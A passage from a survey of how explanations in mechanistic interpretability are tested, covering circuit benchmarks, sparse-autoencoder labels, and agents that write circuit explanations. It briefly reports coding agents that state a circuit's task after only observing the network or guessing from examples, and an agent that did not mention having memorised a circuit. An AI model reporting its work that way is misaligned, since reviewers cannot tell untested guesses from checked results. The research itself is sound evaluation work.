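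The three tasks also differ in how good their evidence is. In the feature task, the correct answers are labels that a language model wrote, so an explainer that reproduces them has only learned to agree with another explanation. In the other two tasks, the answers come from changing the activations or input of the model being explained and recording what it does, so a researcher can check a prediction by running the experiment.

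## Tests where the right explanation is known

When an explanation scores badly on an ordinary network, the method that produced it may have failed, or the network may work differently than the tester assumed. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by building a network whose computation they know and checking which methods recover that computation.

### Networks with a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might compute the fraction of letters so far that are "x", which for "xaxb" gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The compiler reserves a coordinate of the residual stream for a variable that is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. It then sets the weights of an attention head to average this variable over the text so far. Since the weights aren't trained, anyone can read the true circuit off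 the program.

Compiled networks differ from trained ones in ways that could make a method look better or worse than it is. Each variable in a compiled network has its own coordinates, so a method that inspects single neurons may do well here and fail on a trained network. Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo superposition, which these compiled networks don't have. The compiler's creators acknowledge that its networks are less expressive, efficient and realistic than real transformers, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model with it.

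*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers that are closer to ordinary ones, because gradient descent sets their weights. The training has three requirements:

1. The network must give the same outputs as a known program.
2. Copying a circuit component's activation from another input must change the output exactly as copying the matching variable changes the program's output.
3. Copying the activation of any component outside the circuit must change nothing.

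An older training method without the third requirement failed to produce networks that correctly implement the circuits. Passing interchange interventions on the components in a circuit therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network is idle.

On these networks, ACDC, which tests and removes one edge at a time, identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, the mask training of Cao and colleagues. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points between the original and the corrupted input. *InterpBench* argues that a method which fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on the most advanced ones. That is plausible, though a method could also fail because the networks were trained in an unusual way. Success is weaker evidence than failure,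 because each network contains only one algorithm and the method never has to separate it from thousands of others.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared many methods on the same tasks and models. For circuits, they calculate

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and C, N and ∅ are the circuit, the full network and the network with everything ablated. If these have logit differences of 2.5, 4 and −2, f is 4.5/6, or 0.75. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes and measure the average distance between f and 1, so that a method can't gain from a lucky choice of size.

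This score still compares only outputs, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve the indirect-object task with a known circuit. On that model, they measured how often a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | True edges ranked higher (1 is best) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
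| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with averages as replacement values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Trained mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |

The two columns rank the methods differently. Exact patching of each edge came closest to GPT-2's behaviour on the indirect-object task, but on the model with the known circuit it tended to rank the true edges below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, or that testing edges separately gave misleading results. Because the columns concern different models, they don't prove that a good behavioural score goes with a wrong circuit in GPT-2, but they do show that the score is a poor substitute for knowing the true circuit. The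 trained mask did about as well as most forms of attribution patching, so the weak result for masks on the 86 networks may not apply to every kind of mask.

The benchmark also scores circuits on how well they do the task, and a circuit that always matched the full model would score about 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 3.20 for circuits in Gemma-2 2B. These circuits do the task better than the full model, presumably because they leave out components that work against the right answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2. They may be useful for locating the components that help with the task, but they don't accurately describe what the model does.

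### Alignments, masks, latents and neurons

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a language model stores a variable from a hand-written algorithm. For addition, the variable is the carry. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so the algorithm carries 1 and gets 42. In 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If the experimenter replaces the first sum's carry with the second's, the algorithm outputs 32. The model should also output 32 after the same swap in its activation, if the method has found the right part.

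Mueller and colleagues compared trained masks with the rotations that distributed alignment search learns. The masks selected from raw coordinates of the activation (which the benchmark calls neurons), latents of public sparse autoencoders, and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in the best layer, in percent.

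| Method | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (Gemma-2) | Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | Carried one (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 93 | 85 | 65 |
| Mask over neurons | 84 | 71 | 58 |
| Mask over principal components | 81 | 70 | 56 |
| Mask over SAE latents | 65 | 72 | 55 |
| Copying the whole activation | 77 | 62 | 45 |

The latents of sparse autoencoders were generally no better than raw neurons, and for the position of the answer they did worse than copying everything. The rotations did best, but the comparison favoured them because gradient descent had fitted them to the hypothesised variable on the same measure later used to score them, while the latents were fixed before anyone chose the task. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a method can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of.

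No one knows the right explanation for these language models either. Mueller and colleagues note that the low scores for the carried 1 in addition may mean that every method missed it, or that the models add without carrying.

The indirect-object task shows how learned and hand-written explanations can improve each other. Wang and colleagues had found by hand that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the subject's position and its identity. Mueller and colleagues searched for the best way to divide these signals among whole heads and got three heads for position and one for identity. The squared error in the predicted logit difference was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity, and it fell to 2.20 and 2.08 when they used learned directions inside the heads. Wang and colleagues had identified useful components, but whole heads were too coarse to separate the two signals fully.

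Arad and colleagues report that other teams later improved on several of these results. One team averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and edge pruning. Another resampled the training examples and discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample to the next. Both approaches often matched or beat the earlier methods, but no method was best in every test. For example, on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the resampling method had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

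For variables, a third team added nonlinear functions to the alignment search. In Llama-3.1, accuracy rose from 64% to 79% for the variable holding a city's country, but stayed at 65% for the carried one in addition. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. It is somewhat reassuring that the third team's simpler version, which is less able to do this, performed about as well as the more flexible one. Running both on untrained models would be a better test, since flexible maps have reached 100% accuracy on such models.

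### Human knowledge as the answer key

When researchers can't build the network themselves, they can use an existing hand-written explanation as the standard. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) does this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. It compares sparse autoencoders with supervised dictionaries, whose entries stand for properties people already consider relevant, such as which name is the indirect object. A simple way to get the entry for "Mary" is to average the activations from all sentences where Mary is the indirect object and subtract the overall average. Researchers can then edit the model by subtracting the entry for "Mary" and adding the one for "Anna".

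The supervised dictionaries approximated the activations very well and gave excellent control over the model. The sparse autoencoders also had interpretable latents for the task, but these gave less control over the model, whether the training text came from the task or from the web. Some concepts that affected the model's answer had no clear latent because the autoencoders captured slightly stronger concepts instead. In other cases, the autoencoders split a property with only two values among many latents that were harder to interpret.

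This is good evidence that the activations contained a better dictionary than the one training found. However, people can only build a supervised dictionary if they already know the relevant properties. If they choose the wrong properties, as with black and white discs in Othello-GPT, the standard is wrong too.

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, use hand-written circuits more directly, as the correct answers for testing a learned method. They train a small sparse autoencoder on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads for ten prompts. Half are ordinary task sentences and half are corrupted ones, for instance with a third name that leaves no right answer. They record each head's most active latent on each prompt, and include a head in the predicted circuit if many of these latents appear only on the ordinary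 sentences. The process usually takes less than 15 seconds. Its predictions agreed with three published circuits better than the predictions of ACDC and two other methods did in all but one comparison.

The method tests whether a head's output differs between the two kinds of prompt, not whether the head affects the answer. High agreement therefore means that it finds the heads people found, including any they chose by mistake. Wang and colleagues showed that their circuit was incomplete, so a method would score lower for finding a head that they missed.

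### Two analyses of "greater than"

Researchers have also analysed the same behaviour both by hand and with a learned method. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any number above 32 is a sensible answer. They found a circuit in which the last MLP layers raise the probability of later years, and examined one important layer neuron by neuron.

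Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with a transcoder in place of that layer. They ran 100 prompts, one for each possible starting year, and ranked the latents and neurons by how much their activations varied. Then they kept only the top few of either kind, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones.

With fewer than 24 units, the latents did better than the neurons. A handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. The most variable latents each respond to a range of starting years and promote the years that follow. The transcoder's weights also connect these latents to two-digit numbers through an attention head in an earlier layer. This connection is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only about 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit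 numbers.

Including the 24th latent sharply reduced performance. That latent raised all years about equally, so it didn't help separate valid years from invalid ones. Dunefsky and colleagues also show the curve without it, but they identified it as bad only after seeing the drop. Even the full transcoder did not recover all of the original model's performance. Both analyses give the layer the same role, but the learned one is shorter partly because it leaves out some of what the layer does.

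Dunefsky and colleagues also chose latents at random and, as with the latent for Polish surnames, guessed their meaning without reading the text that activates them. They guessed that one latent responds to semicolons in citations, and the activating text they had not read included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

### Tens of thousands of correct explanations

All these tests assume there is one right answer. In the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, the 85 perfect circuits could be read as logic gates in a total of 45,543 ways, and the search that began with algorithms added another 159 explanations. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms.

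One neuron from a similar network shows where the numbers come from. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. To read it as a logic gate, someone has to choose a boundary between "on" and "off". The neuron means "not both" if the boundary is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321. Either reading can be part of a consistent account of the circuit, because the reader can choose gates for the later neurons to suit. The circuit has 24 such accounts.

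The counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. For example, two of the matching algorithms, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same two neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, and most people would call them the same algorithm. Many explanations do still differ in which neurons they use or what those neurons compute.

A person or an optimiser may stop searching at the first explanation that passes, even if many others would pass too. Both can search for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, the person with a patching tool and the optimiser by training a mask. People also search by hand for places where an algorithm fits, and gradient descent can do the same search. Méloux and colleagues quote phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit" from well-known hand-written work as signs that its writers expected only one circuit.

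Hand-written explanations can be partly defended. The circuit search only required a circuit to give the right answers when run on its own, whereas Wang and colleagues also tested what individual heads do. Many of the 85 circuits might fail such tests. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed every possible interchange intervention.

Larger networks may have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, it can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

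### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a still smaller network to show what kind of evidence can reduce the number of candidate explanations. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If ablation sets a component to 0, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all give the right output for both inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats them alike can break it.

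An intervention can distinguish these circuits. If X is set to 0 but A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B still predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both. Adding experiments can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but cannot enlarge it.

The paper proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug in a clinical trial. A researcher would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The result would come with a margin of error and a comparison with a null hypothesis, usually that the method would do as well on a network without the learned computation. If B randomised networks give a score and r of them do at least as well as the real one, then

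p = (1 + r) / (1 + B).

If three of 100 randomised networks do as well as the original, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Randomising only one block tests whether that block matters, and using a partly trained copy tests whether the explanation depends on later training.

For a hand-written circuit like the one for indirect objects, the proposal would require several additions:

- The researchers would say in advance which interventions the circuit should predict, and which rival circuits they will test.
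- Instead of a single figure of 87% of the model's performance, they would report how much the figure changes with other prompts and ablation methods.
- They would apply the same procedure to altered networks.
- If several circuits passed, they would publish all of them.

Most of this is feasible, and the first addition would limit researchers' freedom to choose tests after seeing the results. The comparison with scrambled networks is much harder to do by hand. A computer can train a mask on twenty of them overnight, but a person can't easily repeat a long analysis twenty times, and would probably notice which networks were scrambled. Randomising all the weights would also make the test too easy, because GPT-2 with random weights doesn't choose the right name, so there is no behaviour to explain. It would be more practical to finish the circuit by hand and then compare it with many other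 circuits of the same size in the same network.

Error bars also can't solve the problem of multiple explanations. They show how much a result varies across repeats of the same procedure, and a procedure could return explanation A every time even if B works equally well. The paper acknowledges this and says its framework isn't meant for exploratory work, which is how many hand-written explanations begin. The example with two copies was easy because its designers knew which intervention would separate them. In a large network, pathways may back each other up on some inputs but not others, and finding the interventions that reveal this is still an open problem.

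## What a person can check and what needs a machine

A person can test one part of a hand-written explanation without testing the rest. Researchers who studied the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M had labelled one attention head a previous-token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested that head on 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still fit some inputs, but it is too simple, though this result is not evidence against the circuit's other labels.

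A learned dictionary is much harder to check in this way, because a person can read only its labels. An SAE with 73,728 latents needs a label for each one, and at ten minutes per label, one person would need about six years of full-time work to check them all. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, such as 5%, which would still take about 600 hours. The sample would also give only a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, without identifying the wrong labels outside it.

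### Labels and their scores

Language models write most labels, and other language models grade them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. A program searches ten million tokens of text for passages that activate a latent. A language model reads 40 short passages with the activating words marked and writes a label. A second model then uses the label to predict whether the latent activates on other passages. One latent was active on "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label mentioned return and reversal. If the label is good, the second model should predict that the latent activates on "a return of responsibility" but not on a passage about frozen pizzas.

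| Score | Task for the second model | Estimated cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the right words are marked | $676 | 0.69 |

Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels for a million latents would cost $200. Checking them with detection, the cheapest score in the table, would cost almost thirty times as much.

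A latent's label depends on which passages it is based on. Labels based only on the passages that activate the latent most strongly were concise and helped the second model reject irrelevant text, but they missed many passages with weaker activations. Labels based on the full range of activations covered more passages, though some were too vague to be useful. A test that used only the most strongly activating passages would not show this difference.

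Some latents are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words connected with reputation, but its label scored only 0.6 on detection, where chance is 0.5. For such latents, Paulo and colleagues intervened on the latent while the model was writing and measured whether the resulting text made the label easier to guess. Unlike the scores in the table, this tests the latent's effect on the model.

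Label scores often fail to separate trained networks from random ones, and they vary a lot between repeats of the same test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored latents from two models while changing one thing at a time, such as the corpus or the random choice of passages. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means each latent keeps its score and 0 means the differences between latents are pure noise. When they drew new passages from the same corpus, reliability was about zero for simulation and below 0.2 for detection. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

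Average scores changed much less, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal the problem. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' test, had a reliability of about 0.25 when the researchers only paraphrased the label. The design of the SAE mattered less than these choices, so a published difference between two designs may come from the text sampled for each. The samples were small and one model did all the scoring, so the exact figures may not carry over to other set-ups. But anyone who chooses a latent for its high score should first repeat the test on new passages.

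### One neuron, several meanings

People who read the examples themselves can make the same mistake. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports which sentences from different datasets most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described people taking documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Each list suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron, and someone who saw only one list would have had no reason to doubt it.

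Two researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in the space of activations, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A consistent pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

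Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten that lie furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the same direction ends at a different topic in each. They also found some real trends. In the novels, a word became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction in 27% of the word and neuron pairs tested, but only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and a Wikipedia dataset. They advise testing a proposed meaning on several datasets, which takes little work for one neuron.

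### Text that should activate a latent

A label can fit every example a reader sees and still be too broad. If all the passages that activate a latent are about watermelons, the reader still doesn't know whether the latent activates on every passage about watermelons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by giving a language model 15 activating passages and asking for ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The language model never saw a label, so a bad label could not lower the score.

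In an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples, so the passages themselves do not explain the failures.

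Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven designs Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka SAEs. One known cause is absorption, which stops a "starts with S" latent from activating on "short". These averages cover only common latents that still activated on shortened passages, a filter that excluded 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. Nobody knows how sensitive the excluded latents are, and they could easily include one for something rare and dangerous.

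### Agents that write explanations

By 2026, AI agents were also writing circuit explanations like those people write. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and tools for running experiments such as activation patching. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, tested them and wrote a description. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles in the original paper. The agent agreed with the published roles fairly often but not consistently. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once, did about as well.

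Some of this agreement may have come from memorisation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experiments, its answer listed individual heads by number and described their roles. GPT-5, which did the grading, had also memorised the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, so its reports gave little sign of memorisation.

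Haklay and colleagues then mixed the experimental results with shuffled data. Claude's accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled part reached about 70%, then dropped sharply. A model that relied only on memory would not have been affected, so Claude must have used the experimental results. Claude may have done well with moderate noise because it found the pattern despite the noise, or because it remembered the answer.

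They also tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. By this measure, the agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the published ones. The measure does not test the descriptions, so a well-chosen group of heads could still have the wrong label.

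In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 *InterpBench* circuits with known programs. The circuits are obscure, which reduced the risk that the agent had memorised the answers. The agent had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles, describe it, and work out each circuit's overall task. The best of four language models on each measure got 79% of the roles and 83% of the tasks right. Always choosing the most common role would have got 44% of the roles right.

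The agents were better at proposing explanations than at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tests were weaker. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, which newer models probably make less often.

The result was more worrying when Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without prescribing a procedure. It identified the overall task about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did with the same model. But it ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. A reader can't tell from the final answer which of these happened, so they also have to check the record of experiments.

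Good results on small networks also did not guarantee good results on a real one. Khan and colleagues tested three models on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one, although Gemini had written the best descriptions of the 84 small circuits. Gemini often mistook signals that only correlate with the answer for causes of it.

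Agents that work with SAEs show a similar weakness. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks. The agents came close to an expert baseline at finding latents that separate a concept from similar ones, but were far behind it at using latents to steer what a model writes.

Developers have also begun to automate the checking. In *Mechanist* (2026), one agent proposes hypotheses, another runs the experiments and a third examines the evidence, and GPT-5.4 provides an additional review. This makes a second check easy to get, but Barez and colleagues warn that an explaining model can repeat the same systematic error in everything it analyses. A reviewing model with similar training might well miss that error.

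### Whether a person has to understand the explanation

Barez and colleagues want automation to assist human investigators rather than replace them, because people contribute scepticism and background knowledge that automated systems lack. Machines would label everything, and people would examine a random sample and whatever seems relevant to safety. This keeps the human workload manageable, but the choice of what seems relevant to safety depends on labels that nobody has checked. If a latent for deception had a harmless label, a person would examine it only if it happened to be in the random sample.

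People can sometimes check an explanation without understanding all of it. For compact proofs, a computer can run the verifier without anyone reading the whole explanation. A person has to understand the verifier and the claim it checks, but only once.

Critics doubt that a model's behaviour can be explained in a text short enough to read. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been able to produce it. A short summary would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are. The essay cites a months-long analysis of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which the components identified for one task performed less well when the task's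 format changed slightly.

This argument is convincing for whole models but less so for single behaviours. For example, researchers could explain in one sentence why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, and check that explanation against the training data. The essay recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead of individual parts. Those patterns need checking too, because the random directions in BERT, which were also patterns across many neurons, seemed as meaningful as single neurons.

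The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, is willing to accept explanations that nobody can read. In one example, a model predicts that a camera will show a human face, and the explanation has to show whether the model is predicting that a person will be there or that someone will tamper with the camera. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers explanations with as many parameters as GPT-3 (175 billion). A computer could search for such an explanation while the model trains, if researchers had a precise definition of an explanation and a way to verify one. ARC concedes that some explanations may be larger than the model and that it hasn't proved the search is feasible.

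Like Gross and colleagues, ARC would replace worst-case proofs with estimates for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to treat parts as unrelated unless the explanation identifies a connection. It measures an explanation in bits, adding the information needed to state it to the surprise that remains afterwards. Its example is a logic circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations:

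1. With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the total is 256 bits.
2. The last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106, for a total of about 107.
3. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and "something or its opposite" is always true. Checking all the matching gates brings the cost of the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

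A lookup table of all 256 outputs would take 256 bits, so by this measure it would be no better than having no explanation.

The method has worked on some small networks. For one that picks the largest of several numbers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from compact proofs were. ARC's *AlgZoo* studies networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It fully explains one with 10 parameters, using only a handful of calculations to predict an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The researchers more or less understand another with 32 parameters, but they do not understand one with 432.

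That network has 16 hidden neurons, and the researchers could describe five of them. One of these approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They also built a larger network by hand that solves the task with 99% accuracy. But they could not use this knowledge to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as they could by running it on random examples, and they would consider doing so a major breakthrough. So far, ARC claims a full understanding only of networks small enough for a person to analyse by hand.
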